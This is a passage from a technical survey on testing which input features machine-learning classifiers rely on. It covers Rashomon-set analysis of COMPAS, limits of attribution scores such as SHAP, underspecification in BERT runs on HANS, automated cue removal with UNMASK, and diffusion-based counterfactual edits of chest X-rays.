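Scrambling race and sex increases the reference model's error by 9%. Among other models that predict nearly as well, the increase ranges from zero to 56%. The 9% therefore measures how much one model relies on race and sex, and is little evidence of whether predicting the score requires them.

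Scrambling the second group of features (age, priors and the felony charge) increases the error of every model in the set by at least 77%, so no good model in this class can ignore all three at once. Every model in the set also relies more on this group than any of them relies on race and sex, since the lowest reliance on this group is 1.77 and the highest on race and sex is 1.56. This difference is less certain beyond this sample because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

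In an earlier version of the paper, linear classifiers predicted recidivism itself, measured by arrests within two years, for 6,172 defendants. With a margin of about 5%, reliance on race and sex ranged only from 1.00 to 1.12. The later analysis used a different target, model class and margin, so the narrower range can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### What a developer can do with the range

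If the largest reliance in the set is low, a developer can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. If the smallest reliance is high, every accurate model in the class relies heavily on the feature. Where the range is wide and starts near 1, as it does for race and sex, the developer can choose how much an accurate model relies on the feature. Theorem 1 of Sen and colleagues already suggested that accurate models can differ in this way, but it allowed any function, whereas the alternatives here are models of a kind that people actually train.

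The lower limit of 1.00 is not quite conclusive, because it allows up to 10% more squared error and because a model with a reliance of 1 may still give different predictions to people who differ only in race, as the example with the two races shows. The last row of the table is more useful to the developer. A model trained without the race and sex columns cannot respond to them, and leaving them out lowered the error by 6%.

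The model could still respond to proxies. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior misdemeanour convictions may partly stand in for race, because police arrest some groups disproportionately for minor and drug-related offences. The number of priors is also a reasonable predictor of risk, and their division of the features treats it as entirely acceptable.

### What the range leaves out

None of these models is COMPAS, so to draw conclusions about it, Fisher and colleagues assume that their class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. For race the concern is proxies, because COMPAS is known not to use race explicitly. If the assumption holds, race, sex and their proxies play at most a modest part in the COMPAS score, but nobody can check the assumption without access to the program.

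Fisher and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by simulating data from a curved relationship and analyzing it with linear models. The intervals covered the true reliance at the intended rate when the curvature was moderate, but not when it was strong. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

The model class also limits the range. The upper figure of 3.61 for age, priors and the felony charge is the highest reliance any model in the class can reach, whether it predicts well or badly, so COMPAS may rely on them more. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, searched for good models across several classes at once and found that a feature's importance could vary substantially between classes. A range computed for kernel models alone may therefore be too narrow.

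The choice of margin is also a matter of judgement. A larger margin includes more models, so the range of reliance can widen but not narrow. A developer who would accept 10% more error in exchange for less reliance on race should use a larger margin than one who would accept only 1%.

Missing features can also change the range. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) predicted loan default from credit records, adding one feature at a time. When the only feature was the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carried a balance, it was clearly important in every good model. Once they added other features, the interval for its importance included zero, which on their scale means no reliance. Their method widens the interval to allow for unrecorded features, but the analyst has to supply a limit on how much those features could matter.

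The choice of model also matters more in some cases than in others. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fits small decision trees to the decisions of individual judges. For one judge, the good trees mostly use the same features. For another, one good tree splits on age, while a second leaves out age and uses whether the person has a medical condition. Someone who found only the first tree might conclude that age is essential to predicting that judge's decisions.

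### Training the same classifier again

Models of the same class trained on the same data may still respond differently to changes in their inputs. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers in which a pretrained encoder turns each image or text into a list of numbers and a simple linear classifier assigns a class to that list. Starting from an example's list, they searched for a nearby point with a different class and recorded how often the search succeeded. They used the same limits on distance and number of steps for every model on a dataset.

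On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two encoders gave accuracies about one percentage point apart, but their success rates differed by 65 points. Part of that gap may come from the encoders themselves, since the same distance can mean different things in two encodings. Gemou and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier from different random starting points. For film reviews encoded with the language model BERT, accuracy was the same to two decimal places, while the success rate varied by 33 points. For one encoder on chest X-rays, the rate varied by only 6 points.

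The explanation is mostly geometric. Two linear classifiers can classify nearly all the test examples correctly and still differ in how far those examples lie from their boundaries. Examples near the boundary are easier to flip, particularly if examples of the other class are also nearby. When Gemou and colleagues strengthened a penalty on large weights during training, the success rate changed along with the average distance to the boundary, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

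These searches change the encoder's numbers in whatever direction flips the class, so they do not measure reliance on any named feature, and the result may not correspond to any real image or review. But they show that a test result for one trained model may not hold for another, even if the two differ only in their random starting point.

### Whether attribution scores can replace direct tests

If each model needs its own test, feature attribution methods such as SHAP might offer a quick one, since they give every feature a score for a particular prediction. Integrated Gradients, another common method, adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

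Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- Completeness: the scores of all features add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline.
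- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also requires the baseline to include values some distance from the input, and the model class to be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

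Now suppose someone sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that small changes to the feature leave the output alone or that they alter it. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the first is true, and sensitivity the probability of a correct answer when the second is true, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then, however the person uses the score,

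$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\leq 1.$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the score already achieves a sum of 1.

A case with one feature shows why. Let the feature $x$ range from −1 to 1, with all baseline values equally likely, and take a person with $x=0.5$. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output for that person minus the model's average output.

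| Model | If $x$ rises slightly from 0.5 | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | output rises | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\min(0,2x)$ | output stays the same | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\min(-x,3x)$ | output falls | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The three models get the same score even though they respond in opposite ways or not at all. The score combines the model's behaviour near this person with its behaviour far away, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Linearity lets the proof treat one feature at a time, so the argument extends to models with many features.

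A positive score here shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, since a feature that never affects the output would get zero. But this person can't tell from it whether a higher or lower value would help. A score of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant, because its effects on inputs similar to this person's and on very different inputs can cancel out.

The theorem is about the worst case, and someone who knows more about the model may do better. For example, attribution methods generally recover the behaviour of a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler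 methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

In *Feature salience*, a more recent study of the heatmaps that drew attention to the copyright tag on the horse pictures, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In a second version half of each did, and in a third none did. Networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their score for ranking dogs above cats (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with the label. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 whether or not the watermark went with the label.

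All five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained over 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while the watermark's association with the label in training explained at most 3%. The highlighting isn't necessarily wrong, since a watermark may change the output of a network trained without watermarks. But it doesn't distinguish such a network from one that uses the watermark as evidence of a dog.

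### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a direct test, which tries $n$ random values of the feature near the original one and reports sensitivity if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount. It never reports sensitivity that isn't there. If a share $p$ of the possible values would change the output by more than that amount, the test misses the sensitivity with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.4$ and $n=5$, this probability is about 8%.

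The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1%, given a limit on how abruptly the output can change. That is feasible for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large one. For a single column with a few possible values, such as sex in a defendant's record, a few runs test every value for that defendant.

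A developer can also build a model that behaves differently on artificial test inputs than on real ones. Direct queries are impossible when the owner withholds the program, as with COMPAS. SHAP would not help there, because it also has to run the model on altered inputs.

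## Sentence-pair classifiers: the same benchmark score, different wording cues

A natural language inference classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" form a contradiction. This pair comes from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs that researchers often use to train and test such classifiers.

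In MNLI, pairs that share many words are more likely to be entailments, as when "Finally she turned back to him" is followed by "She turned to him". A classifier can therefore get many pairs right by checking whether the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, in any order. This lexical-overlap shortcut wrongly predicts entailment for "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor".

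HANS is a challenge set of such cases. It contains 30 kinds of sentence pair, and in every one the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The right answer is "entailment" for half of the kinds and "not entailment" for the other half. A classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it scores 50%.

### One hundred runs of the same training

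McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the same classifier 100 times to see whether it would handle such sentences the same way each time. They started each run from BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

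| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, shared words in a different order, not entailment | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – passive turned into active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The last two rows show two of the five kinds of pair combined in the row above them. In the first of these two kinds, for example, "The senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "The artist mentioned the senators".

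These differences barely showed in the MNLI results. On average, two classifiers gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out pairs. For 72% of the pairs, either all 100 classifiers were right or all 100 were wrong.

Whether a classifier detected that subject and object had changed places depended heavily on the random seed, but every run failed on the passives. Even the best run got only 55% of the reordered pairs right, when guessing would have given 50%, so none of the 100 classifiers had really learned the grammar.

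*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues compared the weights of the 100 classifiers. The runs that did relatively well on the reordered pairs and the runs that failed lay in separate basins, which are regions of weights with low training error, separated by regions with higher error. The two groups had therefore settled on different solutions.

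### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a general problem. Write $P$ for the population that the training data come from and $\ell$ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. The expected error of a classifier $f$ is then

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

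A training pipeline consists of the data, the type of model and the training procedure. It is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with nearly the same $R_P(f)$. The set of these classifiers is similar to the Rashomon set of Fisher and colleagues, but the Rashomon set contains every good model in a class, whether or not a training procedure would find it.

Underspecification differs from a failure that the training data make unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have carried information missing from the rest of the photograph, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs had to use them, whatever the seed. In an underspecified pipeline, an equally accurate classifier without the fault exists, but it can't be identified by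 held-out accuracy.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train a model several times, varying only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They check that the copies score almost equally well on held-out data, then run stress tests with inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. They count three things as evidence: a large spread in the stress test scores, a weak correlation between those scores and held-out accuracy, and signs that the copies differ systematically, not just through sampling noise.

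In one stress test, D'Amour and colleagues looked for gender stereotypes. They pretrained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. Each model then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. For each model, they correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and a model's accuracy did little to predict where it fell in that range. No model's correlation was close to zero, so picking the random seed with the lowest correlation would have weakened the stereotype without removing it.

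In another test, a model used US veterans' hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen copies, with different seeds and three different types of network unit, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues then ran what amounts to a column test. They shifted the recorded time of day and, in a second version, also deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both features partly reflect hospital routine, such as when staff order tests. Performance fell by different amounts in different copies. Two copies that differed only in their seed changed quite different numbers of decisions, mostly at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamp did just as well on ordinary records, so the developers could have avoided relying on it without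 losing accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the HANS experiment with a larger version of BERT. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered, and the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07. Choosing the run with the best MNLI score would therefore do almost nothing to avoid the shortcut.

### What a challenge set leaves open

HANS shows that classifiers with the same benchmark score behave differently, but it does not isolate the cue responsible. Every HANS premise contains all the words in its hypothesis, and only the right answer varies from pair to pair. The scores therefore cannot show what a classifier would do if fewer words were shared and the meaning stayed the same. A classifier that gets the passives wrong may rely on shared words, or it may have learned too little about passives to do anything else.

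HANS also targets two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken run of its own words, and the other that it implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. A complete clause is itself an unbroken run of words, all of which appear in the premise, so if a classifier concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept, any of the three shortcuts could explain the mistake.

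A counterfactual test of a wording cue has to remove the cue from a sentence pair without changing the correct label, then compare the classifier's output before and after.

### Finding and removing cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a procedure that does this without a list of suspected cues. On MNLI it works as follows.

1. GPT-4o, a language model, receives batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for instance according to whether the hypothesis contains a word like "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against its description, and GPT-4o corrects any mistakes.
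2. The program runs every rule on 5,000 labelled pairs and keeps those that are associated with one of the labels. The association has to be statistically significant in one part of the data and again in the rest. Of 625 proposed patterns, ten remain after this step and the removal of near-duplicates.
3. A further screen looks at pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it usually goes with. The classifier has to choose the cue's usual label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue.
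4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The rule itself confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the old label. If a check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. The classifier labels both versions, and the program compares the probabilities.

The code makes it easy to verify that a word has gone, which is harder to do for an object in an edited image. For pair $j$, write $x_j$ for the original, $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ for the rewritten version and $y$ for the label that goes with the cue. The paired shift is

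$$\Delta p_j=p(y\mid x_j^{\text{cf}})-p(y\mid x_j).$$

If the classifier relies on the cue, removing it should lower the probability of $y$ and make the shift negative. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Unlike a flip rate, the average shift also reflects changes too small to alter the final label.

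In one of the original pairs, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". In the rewritten hypothesis, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The edit also deletes the word "all" from the premise. The two sentences still contradict each other, but they no longer contain words such as "no" and "all".

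### Which cues BERT and RoBERTa relied on

By this rule, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, relied on six. The verdicts were the same for all three random seeds. The table lists six of the cues, with the number of pairs available for each test and the average shift in BERT.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Shift (points) | Confirmed for |
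|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Absolute word in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
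| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue is associated with its label in the data. For the last cue, 83% of the pairs that contain it are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction are nearly 5 to 1. Contradictions make up about a third of all pairs, so the overall odds are about 1 to 2. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of roughly 10.

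All ten cues had passed the screen in step 3 for both models, so RoBERTa chose the label that went with each cue too often on ordinary data. Yet removing four of the cues had no confirmed effect on RoBERTa, and for three of those four its average shift was smaller than three points. Something else that tends to accompany the four cues may have led RoBERTa to choose those labels too often. Both models received the same edited sentences, so a difference in the edits can't explain why BERT reacted and RoBERTa did not.

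There is only weak evidence that neither model uses the cue with an odds ratio of 10, although Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a striking example of a strong correlation that both models ignore. BERT's average shift was −7.4 points, almost the same as for negation words, which passed the test. But there were only 27 pairs for this cue, compared with 421 for negation, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The cue is also nearly a special case of the one above it in the table, which BERT did rely on. It is therefore safer to say that the test could not confirm that BERT relies on this cue than to conclude that BERT ignores it.

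Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical screen again selected ten cues for each dataset, all of them lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent" or "worst" and "terrible". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test. None of the 13 passed, and the average shifts were under one point.

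The classifier may still rely on words like "superb". The edits had to keep each review as positive or negative as before, so other words still expressed the same opinion, and the classifier responded to those. The result shows that rewriting a text with GPT-4o doesn't by itself change a classifier's output much, which makes the larger shifts on MNLI more credible. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this check with only one seed and one model.

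### How far to trust the edits

A human reviewer examined 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The count was 49 out of 50 for a second task, toxic comments, and 45 out of 50 for sentence pairs. The five failures on sentence pairs were borderline cases, such as GPT-4o softening "never" to "rarely".

That error rate is low for a rewriting task but not negligible next to a threshold of three points. Suppose 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair. On those pairs, the probability that a perfect, fully certain classifier gives to contradiction would drop from 100% to 0%, so its average shift would be −10 points even if it relied on no cue. Such errors probably do not explain the three cues that affected only BERT, because RoBERTa is the more accurate model and would have responded to a change in meaning too. They could account for some of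 the shift for the contradiction cues confirmed in both models.

Cues that occur together cause a bigger problem. When a pair contained several of the ten cues, GPT-4o tried to remove all of them at once, and the whole shift was attributed to each cue that disappeared. The Nepal edit removed four cues. All four depended on the word "no" in the hypothesis, so if a classifier relied only on negation, the drop would be attributed to all four. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that the measured shift is an upper bound on what a cue contributes by itself. The count of nine out of ten is therefore also likely to be too high.

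An edit can often separate such cues. In the Nepal pair, deleting "all" from the premise would remove the two cues that require an absolute word in both sentences, but leave the negation in place. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test that removed each cue alone, but only on the toxic comments. All ten cues had passed when removed together with others, and nine still passed for BERT when removed alone.

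Removing one cue at a time can also mislead, in the opposite direction. If any one of several negation cues is enough to produce a classifier's prediction, the prediction won't change until all of them are removed, as with the invented lender that accepts either a high age or a high income. A tester needs both versions of the test to tell these cases apart.

### Retraining against the cues

Since the rules can run on any text, Ravuru and Srivastava also used them to retrain the classifiers. In their most successful method for sentence pairs, a simple second model predicts the label from the confirmed cues alone. During training, the method combines this prediction with the main classifier's, so the main classifier gains little from learning to predict the label from those cues. The method also gives more weight to pairs in which a cue and its usual label do not occur together.

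This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT improved most on the reordered pairs, where accuracy had varied so much between the 100 runs. Its average accuracy on those pairs rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, but the standard deviation across three seeds was still 18.5 points, so the retrained pipeline remained underspecified on them, as the original had been.

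A simpler method freezes the network and retrains only its last layer, on data in which every cue is equally common with each label. In BERT, this reduced the average shift from removing the cues by 62%, compared with 52% for a basic version of the two-model method. But it did not meaningfully improve the HANS score and lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points, whereas the basic two-model version reached 63.8% on HANS. A classifier can evidently become less sensitive to a set of cues without getting better at the sentences where those cues mislead, so neither test can replace the other.

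### The opposite ranking on toxic comments

On HANS, RoBERTa does far better than BERT after ordinary training, but BERT did better in a test of detecting toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not and by which of eight demographic identities they mention. They split the comments into 16 groups by label and identity. Accuracy on the worst group was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa.

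Six of the ten cues here included identity terms, such as "black" or "muslim". Removing cues lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points in both models. RoBERTa's better pretraining seems to have kept it from relying on some wording shortcuts in sentence pairs, but not from associating certain groups with toxicity.

The largest shift came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. The test shows that a classifier relies on a cue, but people have to judge whether it should.

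Retraining the last layer, which had done little on HANS, worked best here. It raised accuracy on the worst group to about 72% for both models, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups. For all eight identities, the two-model method was more accurate on harmless comments than versions that used simpler ways to find cues, but less accurate on toxic ones. This matters for fairness because a website that used it would wrongly remove fewer harmless comments that mention these groups, but would miss more of the abuse directed at them.

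### Replacing half of the input

Testers can also check whether a classifier uses the premise at all, without knowing any wording cues in advance. The counterfactual attentiveness test takes pairs that the classifier labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The new premise will almost always be unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer becomes "neutral". The score is the percentage of predictions that change, which should be close to 100% for a good classifier.

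On MNLI, the standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa change their answers for about 74% of the pairs when the premise is replaced. For the rest, something in the hypothesis is enough to produce the same answer regardless of the premise. Adding randomly matched pairs, labelled "neutral", to the training data largely fixes this. It raised the score of T5-large, another language model, on this test from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

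This test doesn't need a language model to edit sentences, so it avoids edits that subtly change the meaning. It does assume that randomly chosen sentences are unrelated. This was true of all 50 MNLI pairs its developers checked by hand, but of only 70% of the pairs they checked in SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, where many sentences describe similar people and scenes.

Replacing a whole sentence changes many features at once, so the test can't identify which part of the hypothesis the classifier relied on. It also fails to detect the lexical-overlap shortcut. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a classifier that only counts shared words will stop answering "entailment" and get a high score. UNMASK can detect that shortcut, but only because a line of code can count shared words. It would miss a cue such as tone or topic, which no simple rule can express.

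### Which of two tied features a classifier learns

When two features always occur together in the training data, as in the example of Janzing and colleagues, a classifier can use either one and be equally accurate on that data, but training may still favour one. To find out which, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to distinguish passages containing both Spanish text and computer code from passages of English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on English text with code. The model classified these passages by language, and the code had little effect.

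They repeated this with 663 pairs of features drawn from a list of 37. For features $A$ and $B$, let $m(A,B)$ be the average log-odds with which the classifier follows $A$ instead of $B$ on the two kinds of mixed passage. A single number for each feature, its strength $s$, predicts the result fairly well:

$$m(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B.$$

This works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers left out one pair and estimated the strengths from the others, they predicted the winner of the missing pair 92% of the time. The strongest features included the language of the passage and spelling with digits in place of letters, both of which affect nearly every word. Whether a passage contained lies or harmful advice was among the weakest, which makes it harder to train a classifier to detect them from data with an accidental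 correlation.

So which feature a model learns is less arbitrary than the definition of underspecification might suggest. Chance matters most when two features are about equally strong. Then, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned, and about 40% of the runs learned neither and gave the same answer to almost everything. Word overlap and word order may be about equally strong for BERT, which would explain why its results on HANS varied so much with the seed. However, nobody has measured their strengths on MNLI, and the two features are not perfectly correlated there.

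Strength also depends on how the classifier learns. When the researchers trained linear classifiers on the language model's internal activations, the resulting strengths correlated only weakly with those from fine-tuning. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually helped a fine-tuned model learn it, but had almost no effect on the linear classifiers.

A more direct remedy is to add mixed examples with the right label, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose. The number of these examples mattered more than their share of the training data. When the researchers added one of the two kinds of mixed passage in full, the classifier also learned the other kind in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one, so a developer who wants a classifier to detect lies can't count on examples of one kind to correct its answers on the other.

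## Image classifiers: adding or removing one visible feature

Chest X-rays often include a pacemaker, a drain, or a letter marking the left or right side, and a classifier can use any of these in place of signs of disease. Relying on chest drains is especially problematic because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung. The classifier will then recognise patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

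In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, using the same approach as several earlier papers. The positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any difference between the sources also distinguished positive X-rays from negative ones. The classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

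Heatmaps often highlighted the side markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the output significantly less.

Testing a classifier at a new hospital would not expose every shortcut. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections. If more men than women tested positive at both places, a classifier could rely on the patient's sex and still classify X-rays accurately at the second.

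*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined the datasets instead, using models each built to detect one kind of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method identifies the shortcuts present in a dataset, but testing whether a particular classifier uses one still requires changing the image.

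### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

A pacemaker is harder to remove from an image than a side marker because it hides part of the chest, which then has to be filled in. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, fill it in with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The procedure has four steps.

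1. Add noise to the X-ray, but not enough to erase the patient's anatomy.
2. Remove the noise gradually. At each step, use a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers to work out which pixel changes would make a pacemaker less likely, and shift the image that way. A penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. From halfway through, allow changes only where the new image clearly differs from the original.
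4. Run the disease classifier on the original and the edited image, and compare its outputs.

For step 3, the program computes a mask $M_t$, which is 1 where the difference is above a threshold and 0 elsewhere. If $x_t^c$ is the partly edited image and $x_t$ is the original with the same amount of noise, the next step starts from

$$M_t\,x_t^c+(1-M_t)\,x_t.$$

The classifier that guides the edit is separate from the one under test. An earlier method ran a whole denoising process at every step to give the guiding classifier a clean image. Weng and colleagues use a quick estimate of that image instead, which cut the time needed to edit the smiles in 1,000 small face photographs from 12 hours to 46 minutes.

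In one example, removing a pacemaker from the image lowered the predicted probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.19. To check that such changes reflect reliance, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers whose reliance on a suspected feature they could predict. They built three training sets for each of four tasks. In the first, every positive example had the feature and no negative example did. In the second, 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives had it, and in the third, half of each did.

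The table gives the results for the first and third training sets. AUROC is a ranking score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the balanced test set, the feature does not predict the label. The last three columns give average changes in the classifier's output after editing.

| Task and feature | Positives with the feature | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, balanced test | Change, ignoring direction | Feature removed | Feature added |
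|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
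| Age of a face, smile | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The classifiers that scored best on the ordinary test set were much worse, and perhaps close to useless, once the shortcut stopped working. Their outputs also changed the most in response to the edits.

The average signed change is more informative than the average absolute change. Removing the pacemaker lowered the output of the classifier trained on the 75% set by an average of 0.14, while the balanced classifier's output rose by 0.01. Their average absolute changes were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.12. The balanced classifier's 0.12 is therefore a rough noise floor, although some of it may arise because that classifier responds to pacemakers differently in different patients.

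In all four balanced classifiers, adding the feature and removing it moved the average output in the same direction. If a classifier responded only to the feature, such as a smile, the two edits would normally move its output in opposite directions, so the editing itself probably had some effect. If that effect is the same for both edits, subtracting the "removed" figure from the "added" one cancels it, and half the difference is the effect of the feature. This effect is 0.33 for the fully biased pacemaker classifier and 0.025 for the balanced face classifier.

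Pacemakers and enlarged hearts tend to occur together, so an edit that removes a pacemaker could also remove signs of disease. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifiers for the medical images only on patients with the disease. The balanced classifiers ranked the edited images almost as well as the originals, so most of the evidence of disease seems to have survived the edits. The largest drop was on skin lesions, from 0.85 to 0.81.

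The figures don't show whether classifiers rely more on pacemakers than on chest drains. Editing changed the confidence that a pacemaker was present by 0.76 on average, but changed the confidence for chest drains by only 0.22, so many drains may have remained partly visible. The drain labels were also less certain. According to the paper's appendix, the dataset had no drain labels for healthy patients, so a model trained on 3,543 labelled images was used to generate them.

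### Changing fur colour in small steps

A test that only compares an image with and without a feature can miss effects that appear only at intermediate levels of that feature. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a young person whose brown hair gradually turns grey and then white. An age classifier might predict an older person when the hair is grey but a young one again when it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the brown-haired and white-haired images would then show no effect.

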